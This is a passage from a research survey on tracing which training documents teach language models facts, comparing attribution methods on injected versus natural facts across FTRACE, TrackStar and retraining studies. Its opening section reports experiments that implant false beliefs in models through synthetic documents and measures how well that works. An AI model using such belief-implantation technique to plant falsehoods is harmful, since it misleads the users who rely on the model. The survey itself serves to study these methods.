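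A second model then judged whether each answer matched the false version of the world or the true one. An answer counted in the belief rate only if it followed the false fact without attributing it to the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate for unseen facts was 0.09 in the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The method worked less well under pressure, for events after the cutoff and in a larger model. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, followed the facts in about 90% of its answers but left the prompt unmentioned in at most 20%.

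The true counterparts also gave the researchers a baseline for looking inside the model. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates the activity of a middle layer into the words it points towards, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "wrong". Just after reading a fact, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. A model trained on documents about one false fact averaged 0.01 for that fact but 0.32 for other false facts. The model trained on many facts averaged 0.01 for both true and false facts in the marked space.

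Some of that drop reflects a general loss of sensitivity. When the researchers put well-known falsehoods in the prompt outside the marked space, the count was 1.74 in the original model but about 0.3 after training. Training may have weakened the signal for falsehood as well as making particular facts seem true.

Fine-tuning on a single false fact had a similar side effect. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. On average, the original model gave the invented things a 1% probability of being real, while models fine-tuned on documents about one false fact gave them 34%, although none of the documents were about these things. The models' confidence in real things hardly changed. *FictionalQA* reports a related effect, in which training on some invented events improved a model's answers about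 others. Injecting an invented person may therefore also change how the model treats other invented names, including those in control questions.

### What the answer key leaves out

In a tracing test, the answer key for the France fact would list the injected documents that name Rome as the capital. These are all the documents that entail the fact, but the key leaves out most of the documents that influence the model's answer. Thousands of pages about Paris lower the probability of Rome, and the key treats them as irrelevant. A method gets the same mean reciprocal rank or recall@k whether it gives the Paris pages strongly negative scores or scores near zero. The problem hardly arises for Velmora, because no document names a different capital for it.

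The label also depends on which answer the researchers trace. If the model still answers "Paris" and they trace that answer, a correct method should rank the Paris pages first and the injected documents among the opponents. The researchers can avoid this by tracing only injected facts that the model has adopted. But adoption depends on plausibility, so this filter favours facts with weak rivals and makes the contradictory facts in a test more like novel ones.

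A model can also use an injected fact in one context and reject it in another. Slocum and colleagues describe a model that applied the inverse cube law when it solved physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to check a text. The first answer likely comes from the injected documents and the second from ordinary physics text, so a single set of proponents for the fact would be right for only one of the answers.

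Entailment can also miss documents that teach the model a fact. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues opened every synthetic document with a warning that its content was false. The warnings weakened the model's belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. A judge would probably decide that such a document does not support the fact, even though training on it made the model more likely to assert the fact.

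Most natural facts are neither novel nor contradictory in this sense, because many documents state them and few contradict them. The closest natural match to a contradictory fact is one that changed during the years the corpus covers, such as who a country's prime minister is. Older pages still name the predecessor, just as the Paris pages still contradict the claim about Rome. Tests on contradictory facts are therefore most informative about how a method would trace facts that have changed.

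## Attribution accuracy on injected and natural facts

FTRACE, Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark, is the best-known evidence that tracing methods do better on injected facts than on natural ones. Half of it uses real facts and half uses invented ones, and the researchers ran the same methods on both. BM25 beat TracIn on the real facts and lost to it on the invented ones.

### The two halves of FTRACE

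The natural half, FTRACE-TREx, uses about 448,000 Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they express. The researchers made 1.56 million training examples by blanking out the subject or object of a fact in each sentence, then fine-tuned mT5, a Google model with 580 million parameters, to fill the gaps. The queries are short template sentences, such as "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", and a method has to find the Wikipedia sentences that state the same fact.

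The facts in this half are real, but the test still injects them through fine-tuning. mT5 had already trained on Wikipedia during pretraining, so the researchers kept only facts whose answer was not among the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning but was its top guess afterwards. The main results for this half therefore don't cover facts that the model learned in pretraining.

The synthetic half, FTRACE-Synth, has 5,000 invented entities, each identified by a number and written in four ways (entity 4 is "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV"). The researchers linked entities at random using 37 relations from the natural half, each with two wordings. One query is "entity-3300 was written in ___", and its answer is "entity-CMXCVII". Each of the 3.19 million training examples states two of the 50,000 facts.

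These are the mean reciprocal ranks, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Wikipedia sentences | Numbered entities |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any example with the right answer | 14.5 | 36.5 |
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| Similarity of the model's internal states | 64.3 | 99.6 |
| TracIn, checkpoints from fine-tuning | 48.6 | 100 |
| TracIn, checkpoints from pretraining | 62.4 | not reported |

TracIn's best score on natural sentences was 62.4, using checkpoints saved before mT5 had trained on any of the fine-tuning examples. With the setting used for the synthetic sentences, it scored 48.6. Its score on the synthetic sentences was 38 points above the first figure and 51 above the second. BM25 also scored higher on the synthetic sentences, by 10 points, even though the researchers had designed the numbered entities in them to reduce shared wording. TracIn improved much more, which moved it ahead of BM25.

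On the synthetic half, BM25's weakness is in its lower-ranked examples. Only 52% of its top ten examples stated the fact, compared with 99.5% for TracIn, a difference that mean reciprocal rank does not capture.

BM25's lead on Wikipedia sentences would survive a search of the full set, but TracIn's lead on numbered entities might not. The researchers scored each query against a pool of all its true proponents, BM25's top 100 results, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 random ones. Because the pool includes BM25's own top results, BM25 would get the same score on the full set. A larger pool could lower TracIn's score but not raise it.

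The size of the candidate pool can greatly affect attribution scores. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested TRAK, a gradient method from 2023, on similar Wikipedia facts. TRAK scored 0.401 against about 300 distractors per query and 0.001 against all 19.6 million sentences.

### What else changed between the halves

The halves differ in much more than whether the facts are real.

| Property | Wikipedia sentences | Numbered entities |
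|---|---|---|
| Wording | Prose by many writers | Templates, two per relation |
| Names | Real names, often shared with other people and places | Four spellings of a number |
| Correct answers before fine-tuning | 24% | 0% |
| Correct answers after fine-tuning | 47% | 81% |
| Different answers among the queries | 2,266 for 31,479 facts | 5,000 for 5,000 facts |
| Average number of proponents per query | 83 | 62 |
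| Can the model infer the fact from other facts? | Sometimes | No |
| Labels | Partly automatic, with some errors | Exact |

Several of these differences favour TracIn on the synthetic half. BM25 splits text at spaces, so it treats "entity-4" and "IV-entity" as unrelated words, while a model can learn that they mean the same thing. Prior knowledge also matters because, as Akyürek and colleagues point out, the right answer to a natural query may have been "close to the surface" before fine-tuning even when it was not the model's top guess. In that case, fine-tuning added little that TracIn could detect.

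The number of different answers probably matters as well. The researchers noticed that attribution methods tend to retrieve examples with the same answer as the query. This lowers accuracy much more when the answer is "piano" or "English", which fits thousands of other facts, than when it is entity 997. The baseline that uses only the answer scored 14.5 on Wikipedia sentences and 36.5 on numbered entities, so the answer alone narrows the search much further in the synthetic half.

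Real names can also cause errors when unrelated people and places share part of the name. For a query about the composer Kenneth Leighton, BM25's top three results were all versions of a sentence about a piano piece he wrote. TracIn's top three were sentences about a pupil of Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Bray and a church on Leighton Road. The researchers changed all of these properties at once, so it is unclear how much of the 51 points comes from each one.

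### Facts that mT5 learned in pretraining

An appendix to the FTRACE paper comes closer to testing natural knowledge. The researchers used saved checkpoints to find facts that mT5 got wrong early in pretraining and right later, and traced these facts with the same methods.

| Method | Facts learned in fine-tuning | Facts learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| TracIn, checkpoints from pretraining | 62.4 | 54.5 |
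| TracIn, checkpoints from fine-tuning | 48.6 | 64.2 |

BM25 beats the better version of TracIn by about 15 points on facts learned in fine-tuning and 13 on facts learned in pretraining, so the stage at which the model learned a fact seems to matter less than the other differences between the two sets of facts. Akyürek and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores across the two sets. The facts learned in pretraining have 2.5 times as many proponents on average, which should make it easier to rank a proponent near the top.

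The answer key is weaker for natural facts. It lists the fine-tuning examples that state a fact, but the model knew the fact before fine-tuning. Its pretraining corpus probably contained some of the same sentences and many other pages that state the fact, and the key omits those other pages.

TracIn is supposed to credit documents for what the model learned while training on them, so it should work best with checkpoints from the period when the model learned the fact. But in both columns it did better with checkpoints from the other period. This suggests that TracIn finds sentences that state a fact largely because their gradients resemble the query's, whether or not the model was learning the fact at the time.

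Its best results came from the gradients of the embedding layer, which stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A text affects only the vectors of the tokens it contains, so two texts with no tokens in common score zero. Akyürek and colleagues add that these gradients carry information about context, since they pass back through the whole model.

### TrackStar on a full pretraining corpus

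Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues ran their test on the corpus that their model had actually learned from. They pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text, and searched all 365 million of its passages for the sources of 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, compares the gradient of a passage with the gradient of a query after correcting both:

$$\text{score}(z,q) = \frac{g(z)\cdot g(q)}{\|g(z)\|\,\|g(q)\|}, \qquad g(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

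- $V$ is the optimizer's running estimate of the squared gradient of each parameter. Dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the score.
- $P$ is a random projection that compresses billions of entries to 65,536 while roughly preserving dot products. The compressed gradients of C4 still take up 87 terabytes.
- $R$ is an approximation of the Hessian. It weakens directions that are common to many passages or many queries, such as those produced by the wording of the query templates.
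- Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors is the normalization that Akyürek and colleagues also used.

The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a model that represents texts as vectors for search. They used a second language model to judge entailment.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall@10 | Rise in probability of the answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | 0.83 |
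| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without $R$ | 0.252 | 0.393 | 1.95 |
| TrackStar without $R$ or normalization | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

BM25 is about twice as good as TrackStar at placing near the top of its ranking a passage that states the fact. TrackStar still ranks such a passage in its top ten, out of 365 million candidates, for 51.5% of the facts. TrackStar does better than BM25 in the last column because that column measures how a passage affects the model, regardless of what the passage states.

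### The tail-patch step

The researchers call the measure in the last column the tail-patch score. They start from the finished model, take one more training step on a single retrieved passage using the original pretraining settings, and record how much the probability of the right answer changes. They do this separately for each of the top ten passages $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$ and average the results:

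$$\text{tail-patch}(q) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Big[p(\text{answer}\mid q;\theta_{z_i}) - p(\text{answer}\mid q;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the finished model and $\theta_{z_i}$ is the same model after one training step on passage $z_i$. If the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.300 and a step on one passage raises it to 0.321, that passage contributes 2.1 percentage points. The score estimates the effect of adding a document to a finished model, as a proxy for the effect of removing the document and repeating pretraining.

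The measure may favour gradient methods. A query's loss is $-\log p$, so by the first-order approximation behind TracIn, one step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the probability by about

$$\Delta p \approx p\,\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

TrackStar's score is a corrected version of the dot product on the right side of the approximation, computed on the same finished model, while BM25 does not use the model. This does not guarantee TrackStar an advantage, however. If the approximation were exact, the version of TrackStar closest to the plain dot product should have done best, but it did worst, at 0.04 points. Chang and colleagues conclude that their corrections remove noise.

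A high tail-patch score also does not show that a passage taught the model the fact. The model's parameters were different when it first trained on that passage, and it may already have learned the fact elsewhere. The score also depends on how much the model can still improve. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's top results raised the probability by 0.69 points for facts the model already got right and by 1.42 points for facts it got wrong.

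That smaller test gives the best evidence that, for natural facts, the passages that state a fact can differ from those that most influence the model. Training steps on sentences that T-REx's automatic labels mark as stating the fact raised its probability by only 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the passages TrackStar chose and 0.41 for BM25's. Even a perfect search for the labelled sentences would therefore have missed passages that influence the model more. This agrees with an earlier experiment in which researchers removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model.

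When a model can have learned a fact only from the listed documents, as with the injected facts in FTRACE, a method that measures influence well should also score well on entailment. On natural facts, a method may score low because it estimates influence badly or because the most influential passages do not state the fact. Mean reciprocal rank does not distinguish between these explanations, which makes the gap between the two halves of FTRACE harder to interpret.

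The gap also depends on the model. TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank rose with model size and during pretraining. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on passages that state a fact. If so, tests on small models exaggerate how far entailment and influence differ in large ones.

### Proponents by how often the corpus mentions a fact

For each fact, Chang and colleagues counted the C4 passages that name both its subject and its object. They sampled up to 1,000 facts from each of six frequency bands, the highest covering 100,000 to a million passages. They then sorted TrackStar's top ten passages for each fact by whether they entail the fact, name both entities without entailing it, name only one entity, or name neither.

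TrackStar retrieved relevant passages most often for facts of moderate frequency. For facts mentioned in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the results entailed the fact and another 40% matched at least part of the name of one entity. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts. For example, the model correctly predicted that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top result was a biography of a California professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed the city from the name. If so, a passage that links the name to Ethiopia is a reasonable source for the guess.

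Relevant results also became less common for facts mentioned in 10,000 passages or more. Some of these queries are faulty, such as one asking which country "City" is in. Saturation is another possible cause.

Other passages seem to have taught the model the form of an answer. For the query about whom Disneyland is named after, TrackStar's top result was a passage stating that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. A fact tracing benchmark counts this result as an error, but a model could plausibly learn from it what kind of answer follows "is named after".

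*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in much smaller models. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. They kept only facts that a model trained on the full corpus learned and a twin model trained without the relevant sentences got wrong. This left 261 facts for Wikipedia and 52 for the openly licensed text.

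The researchers then ranked sentences by how much more they supported the true statement than a false alternative. Across three gradient methods, at most 26% of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model named both entities, as did at most 35% for the other model. TrackStar did best. The same methods worked better for some points of grammar. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the construction being tested.

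K-FAC approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. Among its top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model, 66% named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. About 22% of the results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to normalization, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

Their strict rule for a correct result probably understates what the methods found. When an entity was fairly rare, they also removed sentences that mention it alone from the twin model's corpus. Some of the sentences counted as errors may therefore have helped the model learn the fact.

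The share of the ten highest-ranked candidates that state or could state the fact gives a rough sense of the gap between injected and natural facts. It was 99.5% for TracIn on FTRACE's numbered entities, close to 40% for TrackStar on the most favourable natural facts in C4, and 26% to 35% at best in the models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained. The pools ranged from several hundred candidates to 365 million, so these figures do not isolate the effect of using invented facts.

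### The missing matched comparison

No published study seems to have tested the same attribution method, in the same model, on injected and natural facts matched in frequency, wording and number of competing documents. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a range of methods on altered facts in reworded text and on earlier kinds of fact tracing tests, but the two settings differ in more than the origin of the facts.

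Yu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of invented and real facts, because they report comparable numbers for both. They tested EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, on 50 invented functions with ten documents each, and it recovered 67% of the documents that describe a function. They also used it to select training examples for 50 real facts from FTRACE-TREx, choosing as many examples as the answer key lists for all 50 facts together. The selection contained an average of 17% of the examples that state each fact. BM25 found all the documents about the invented functions and 76% of the examples about the real facts.

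Both methods were less accurate on real facts, and EK-FAC's accuracy fell far more. But the two tests used different models, and the methods searched only 500 documents for the invented functions, compared with 1.56 million training examples for the real facts. Random choice would find 2% of the relevant documents in the smaller set and almost none in the larger one.

A matched test would insert invented facts into a pretraining corpus at several frequencies, choose natural facts that appear in it about as often, and score the same attribution method on both sets, searching the whole corpus each time. The *Hubble* corpus from Wei and colleagues already contains such injected facts, with invented biographies inserted into ordinary web text up to 256 times each. The natural facts would need reliable labels showing which passages state them, and the wording of the two sets would have to vary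 to a similar degree.

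## Retraining with and without the documents that state a fact

An influence score is a prediction about an experiment that nobody has run: if researchers had left a document out of training, how would the model's answer have changed? Counterfactual retraining is that experiment. Researchers train one model on the whole corpus $D$ and another on the same corpus without a set of documents $S$, then compare the two on a query $q$:

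$$\Delta(q,S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(q;\theta_D)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(q;\theta_{D\setminus S})\big]$$

Here $f$ is the measured quantity, such as the probability of the correct answer. Two training runs on the same text can produce different answers, so the averages cover repeated runs with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. A large $\Delta$ means that the documents in $S$ caused part of the prediction, whether or not they state the fact.

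### Cost and noise

Injected facts suit this test because researchers already know which documents belong in $S$. The documents are few, fine-tuning with and without them takes little compute, and a model that never trained on them should do no better than chance. Jiao and colleagues used retraining to check attribution methods. They altered facts in a training set, for example by changing Italy to Canada, and ranked the training examples with each method. They then deleted the ten top-ranked examples for each entity, retrained the model and counted how often it still gave the altered answer. The model gave the altered answer less often when the deletions were based on attribution methods than when they were based on simpler baselines.

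The compute needed for retraining rises quickly when the effects are small. To measure the effect of deleting each of 50 training examples, *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling up attribution, trained GPT-2 small, a model with only 124 million parameters, 2,550 times. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one copy on all the data and 50 copies that each left out a different example.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of one passage on a pretraining run. They trained 32 models of the same size on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, eight in each of four conditions. Models with the same seed were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when the researchers replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch in three of the conditions. In the first, the new sequence contained a 194-token passage about an invented person, Gizmo Harrington. In the second, it contained a similar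 passage about Jimmie Nicol, a real person whose name appears four times in the corpus. In the third, it contained random characters. The fourth condition had no replacement.

Fifty steps later, the models trained on a passage predicted it better than the models trained on the other one. The difference in average loss was 0.039 for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one, and it had the same direction in all eight seeds. By the end of training, the researchers could detect neither difference. But the smallest final difference they could have detected was about 0.025 for the invented person and 0.079 for the real one, so only the result for the invented person is good evidence of forgetting. The models learned the two passages about equally well at first, which makes this a rare matched comparison of an invented and a real subject. But the researchers planted both passages, and the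 loss over a whole passage mostly reflects its wording.

### TRAK's removals from FTRACE

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, argued that an attribution method is useful only if it predicts the results of retraining. Their main measure, the linear datamodeling score, starts from models trained on random subsets $S_1, S_2, \dots$ of the training data. A method predicts the output of each model by adding up its scores $\tau(z,q)$ for the examples in that model's subset:

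$$\text{LDS}(q) = \rho\Big(\big\{f(q;\theta_{S_j})\big\}_j,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z,q)\big\}_j\Big)$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 if the method orders the subsets perfectly and around 0 if its scores are useless. The measure requires 100 to 500 trained models, and Park and colleagues applied it to image classifiers and a small language task.

Their own method approximates a trained network by a linear model. In simplified form, its score is

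$$\tau(z,q) = \phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)\,(1-p_z)$$

where $\phi$ is the gradient of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ after a random projection, $\Phi$ stacks these gradients for all training examples, and $p_z$ is the probability that the model gives the correct output for $z$. The matrix in the middle plays the part of the inverse Hessian. The method also averages over several independently trained models.

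On FTRACE's natural facts, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. Park and colleagues then tested which training examples affected the model's answers. They took 50 facts that mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They removed one of three sets of examples from the 1.56 million in the training set, fine-tuned the model again from the same starting point, and averaged the results over eight models.

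| Examples removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled proponents | 10,780 | 12% |

The models' accuracy was 100% by construction before the researchers removed every example labelled as stating the facts, and it was still about 88% afterward.

One possible reason is that the labels are incomplete, so unlabelled sentences that state the facts remained. Park and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the whole gap between TRAK's picks and the labelled proponents. The models may also have inferred some facts from others, as in the Honolulu example, or learned a general pattern. For example, a model may learn from a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian that a person from Korea is Korean. mT5 may also have been close to the right answers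 before fine-tuning. FTRACE's numbered entities rule out all of these explanations by design, so the model should only be able to guess once their proponents are removed.

The comparison also lacks two useful controls, removing random examples and measuring accuracy on facts outside the 50. TRAK may have selected examples that teach a whole relation, such as how to complete any sentence about nationality. Removing those examples would lower accuracy on many facts at once, and the 34% would overstate how specific TRAK's selections were.

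A later result suggests that a better choice of documents to remove could have achieved more than 34%. Yu and colleagues found that the decisive evidence in a document is in a few tokens, and that standard methods dilute it by averaging over the whole text, an effect known as token dilution. They scored tokens separately and replaced the usual loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose slope does not vanish when the model is confident. On FTRACE's natural facts, this improved the counterfactual retraining results of TRAK and two other gradient methods by up to 4.9 times.

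Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested indirect evidence more thoroughly, though for grammar. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside every sentence that contained the construction, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and retrained. In all 15 cases, accuracy fell further than after removing similar random sentences, by a median of 12 percentage points. For the five phenomena where they could make the comparison, it also fell further than when they removed 60,000 sentences containing the construction. Many kinds of sentence support a rule of grammar, but usually only a few support a person's birthplace. Natural facts probably fall between grammar and injected facts, with nationalities nearer to grammar and birth dates nearer to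 injected facts.

### Deleting facts from a pretraining corpus

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, retrained a whole language model without the documents relevant to chosen questions. They had already found that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training corpus contained about ten relevant documents and over 55% when it contained 10,000. Human annotators given the background text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that those questions were not simply harder.

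For the causal test, the researchers counted a C4 document as relevant if it named both the main entity in the question and the answer. They sorted questions into groups by the number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), took 100 questions from each group and deleted all their relevant documents. This removed about 30% of C4. They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest and compared it with one trained on all of C4.

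Both models did badly on questions with few relevant documents, and the deletions made little difference there. The retrained model did much worse than the original on questions with many relevant documents. This is strong evidence that relevant documents cause a model to learn common facts, but it cannot show which documents mattered. When the researchers checked one relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

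The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues therefore studied only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but this does not show whether the model did worse on them because it lost the facts or because it was weaker overall. Training a third model on a random 70% of C4 would have separated the two causes.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, included such a control. They started from a small model trained on English and continued its pretraining on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text, after removing 500 real facts in one of three ways:

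- Deleting every sentence that names both the subject and the object of a fact, which removed 0.61% of the Persian tokens.
- Deleting every sentence that names the subject.
- Replacing every sentence that names the subject with a neutral one that keeps the name.

For the control, they deleted a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that named a subject or object.

The first method left some evidence of the facts in the training data, probably because ordinary prose spreads a fact over several sentences. If one sentence introduces Albert Einstein and the next says that he died in Princeton, no single sentence names both, so both sentences stay in the data. Injected facts rarely pose this problem, because researchers wrote the documents that state them and can delete those documents whole.

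With every mention of the subjects removed, most of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian. Facts about Iranian people and places, which are much rarer in English text, hardly transferred. Gaber and colleagues found similarly little transfer between English and Arabic with injected facts. Retraining on natural facts therefore supports a conclusion first drawn from invented ones, in a different language and with a different model.

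### Rewriting a short stretch of training

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made retraining practical by repeating only a small part of training. They restored early checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, changed the documents in the next 150 to 500 steps, and repeated those steps. They counted a fact as learned at a checkpoint if the model first answered correctly at that checkpoint and stayed correct until a much later one.

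To suppress learning, they replaced documents about facts the model had learned during the stretch with unrelated documents, nearly always of the same length. To promote learning, they moved forward documents about facts the model learned in the following stretch.

Their first set of facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and they trained five times under each condition. Replacing the documents that name both the subject and the object, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of each stretch, lowered accuracy on the targeted facts but left it 31 to 67 points above the score from always choosing the relation's most common object. When the researchers replaced every document that named either entity, which made up 17% to 44% of the stretch, the model no longer learned the targeted facts. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Moving documents forward raised accuracy in every case but never to 100%,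 although the original model had learned all of these facts by the next checkpoint.

For multiple-choice exam questions, the researchers used BM25 to find 1,000 documents per question and trained three times under each condition:

| Model and question set | Learned facts, unchanged rerun | Learned facts, documents removed | Later facts, unchanged rerun | Later facts, documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
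| 1B, MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.8% | 76.0% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA (science) | 88.7% | 70.2% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 1B, SciQ (science) | 89.8% | 48.3% | 20.4% | 47.1% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

All the effects go in the expected direction but vary widely. Always choosing the most common answer position would score 25% to 28%, so the smaller model barely benefited from the added documents on two of the three question sets. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that adding relevant documents does not guarantee learning and that removing them does not always prevent it.

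Retraining can change a model's answers even when the documents stay the same. The original models had answered every "learned" question correctly, but models retrained from the same checkpoint on the same documents in the same order answered only 78% to 90% correctly. The researchers attribute this to small differences that arise when many processors share the work. If they had compared the altered runs with the original run, they would have attributed to their deletions a drop of 10 to 22 points that came from chance. Park and colleagues measured their falls of 10% and 12% against a similarly selected set of correct answers, so those falls may partly reflect the same effect.

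The search for documents was also imperfect. GPT-5 judged a sample of the matches and found that 10% to 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the question set and search method. Earlier text may also have contributed, because the researchers changed only the last stretch of training before the model learned each fact. When an injected fact first appears in that stretch, there is no earlier text about it that could contribute.

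### Ten experiments in one run

Injection also lets several experiments share one full training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk placed ten experiments in the run in which their model learned about Zorgon's government on Mars. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens. A comparison model had the same starting parameters, the same learning rates and, apart from the changes, the same batches. The two models scored almost the same on benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, 55.2% and 55.5%.

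This design works only if the experiments do not affect one another. Let $Y_i$ be the outcome of experiment $i$, and let the superscript list the experiments included in the run. Experiment $i$ is independent of the others if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \stackrel{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

for every set $T$ of other experiments, where $\stackrel{d}{=}$ means that the two outcomes have the same probability distribution. Checking every combination would require the many runs that the design is meant to avoid. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead resumed training from a checkpoint for 100 steps, replaced about 1% of the text with the material of one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They did this for each experiment in turn and once for all of them together.

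They first confirmed that the test could detect interference between benchmarks with similar questions. Training on the answers to one science benchmark, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on its harder counterpart, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference among their own experiments, with similar results for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. However, 100 steps may be too few to reveal interactions that build up over 100,000 steps.

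The comparison model assigned a very low probability to the correct answers about the four invented passages, so the experimental model's 25% accuracy must come almost entirely from the inserted text. In another experiment, the researchers inserted real benchmark questions with their answers and compared accuracy on them with accuracy on questions they had held back. Four repetitions raised accuracy by about one point and 144 repetitions by 19 points. Real material can therefore have a measurable effect when researchers control how often it appears, although this experiment does not separate learning the fact from memorizing the question.

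One of the ten experiments removed natural text, and its result was much less clear. The researchers found 1,000 passages that an earlier OLMo 2 checkpoint could complete word for word. They replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy of any of these passages, but the new model still completed 74.4% of the passages. Many were software licences and website boilerplate, which occur in many slightly different versions, so an exact search misses most of the sources. The interference test also failed here, because removing a text for 100 steps has no visible effect on a model that has already memorized it.

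### Adding and removing documents as different tests

For an injected fact, one comparison measures both what the documents add and what the model would lose without them, but for a natural fact the two can differ because the rest of the corpus may already support the answer. A positive result on injected documents is evidence that documents of that kind, in that number and at that stage of training, are enough to teach a model the fact. Nadkarni and colleagues' additions suggest that this partly holds for real facts. A positive result on injected documents is not evidence that a model needs the documents stating a natural fact, and Park and colleagues' removal of every labelled proponent suggests that it may not.

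The same limit applies when researchers use retraining to judge an attribution method. A method that cannot find the only cause of an injected fact is unlikely to find the causes of a natural one. A method that succeeds on injected facts may still be unable to choose among the overlapping causes of a natural fact, including documents that never state it. Deleting one of many sources also usually changes little.

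The natural facts most like injected ones are arbitrary details with only a few sources. Kandpal and colleagues' deletions had little effect on such facts because their model had mostly failed to learn them. Larger recent models do learn some of them. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model correctly answered 68% of Ye and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about entities seen once. Deleting those single mentions and retraining would be the closest natural counterpart to an injection experiment, but it would require pretraining a model of that size again, several times if the researchers wanted to separate the effect from noise.

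## One source or many: redundancy and attribution

An injected fact usually has a handful of sources, while a natural fact may have thousands. Redundancy, where several documents state the same fact in different words, could by itself make a method that works on injected facts fail on natural ones. With redundancy, removing any single document has less effect, and the gradients that most attribution methods depend on are smaller.

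### Removing one of ten sources

Suppose that each document stating a fact teaches it to a model with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If the corpus contains $n$ such documents, the probability that the model recalls the fact is

$$R(n) = 1 - 0.5^n$$

If there is only one document, removing it lowers recall from 0.5 to 0. If there are ten, removing one hardly matters:

| Documents removed, out of ten | Recall |
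|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9990 |
| 1 | 0.9980 |
| 5 | 0.9688 |
| 9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 |

A leave-one-out test, which removes one document and retrains the model, gives each of the ten documents an effect of about 0.001. These effects add up to 0.01, about a hundredth of the documents' combined effect.

Such a small effect is also hard to measure. Researchers would need about 12,000 training runs with the document and 12,000 without it for the drop to be twice its standard error. If the fact had a single source, four of each would be enough. The leave-one-out check in *LoRIF* averaged over 50 random seeds even though its training set had only 1,024 sequences. Each deleted sequence was about 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than any document has in pretraining.

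The same problem arises when a model answers questions about a long document. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested 157 facts by masking either the one passage that a benchmark lists as the source or every passage that states the fact. In 41% to 56% of cases, the listed passage looked unnecessary when masked alone, but masking every copy changed the answer. Masking random lines of the same area changed the answer in only 4% to 10% of cases.

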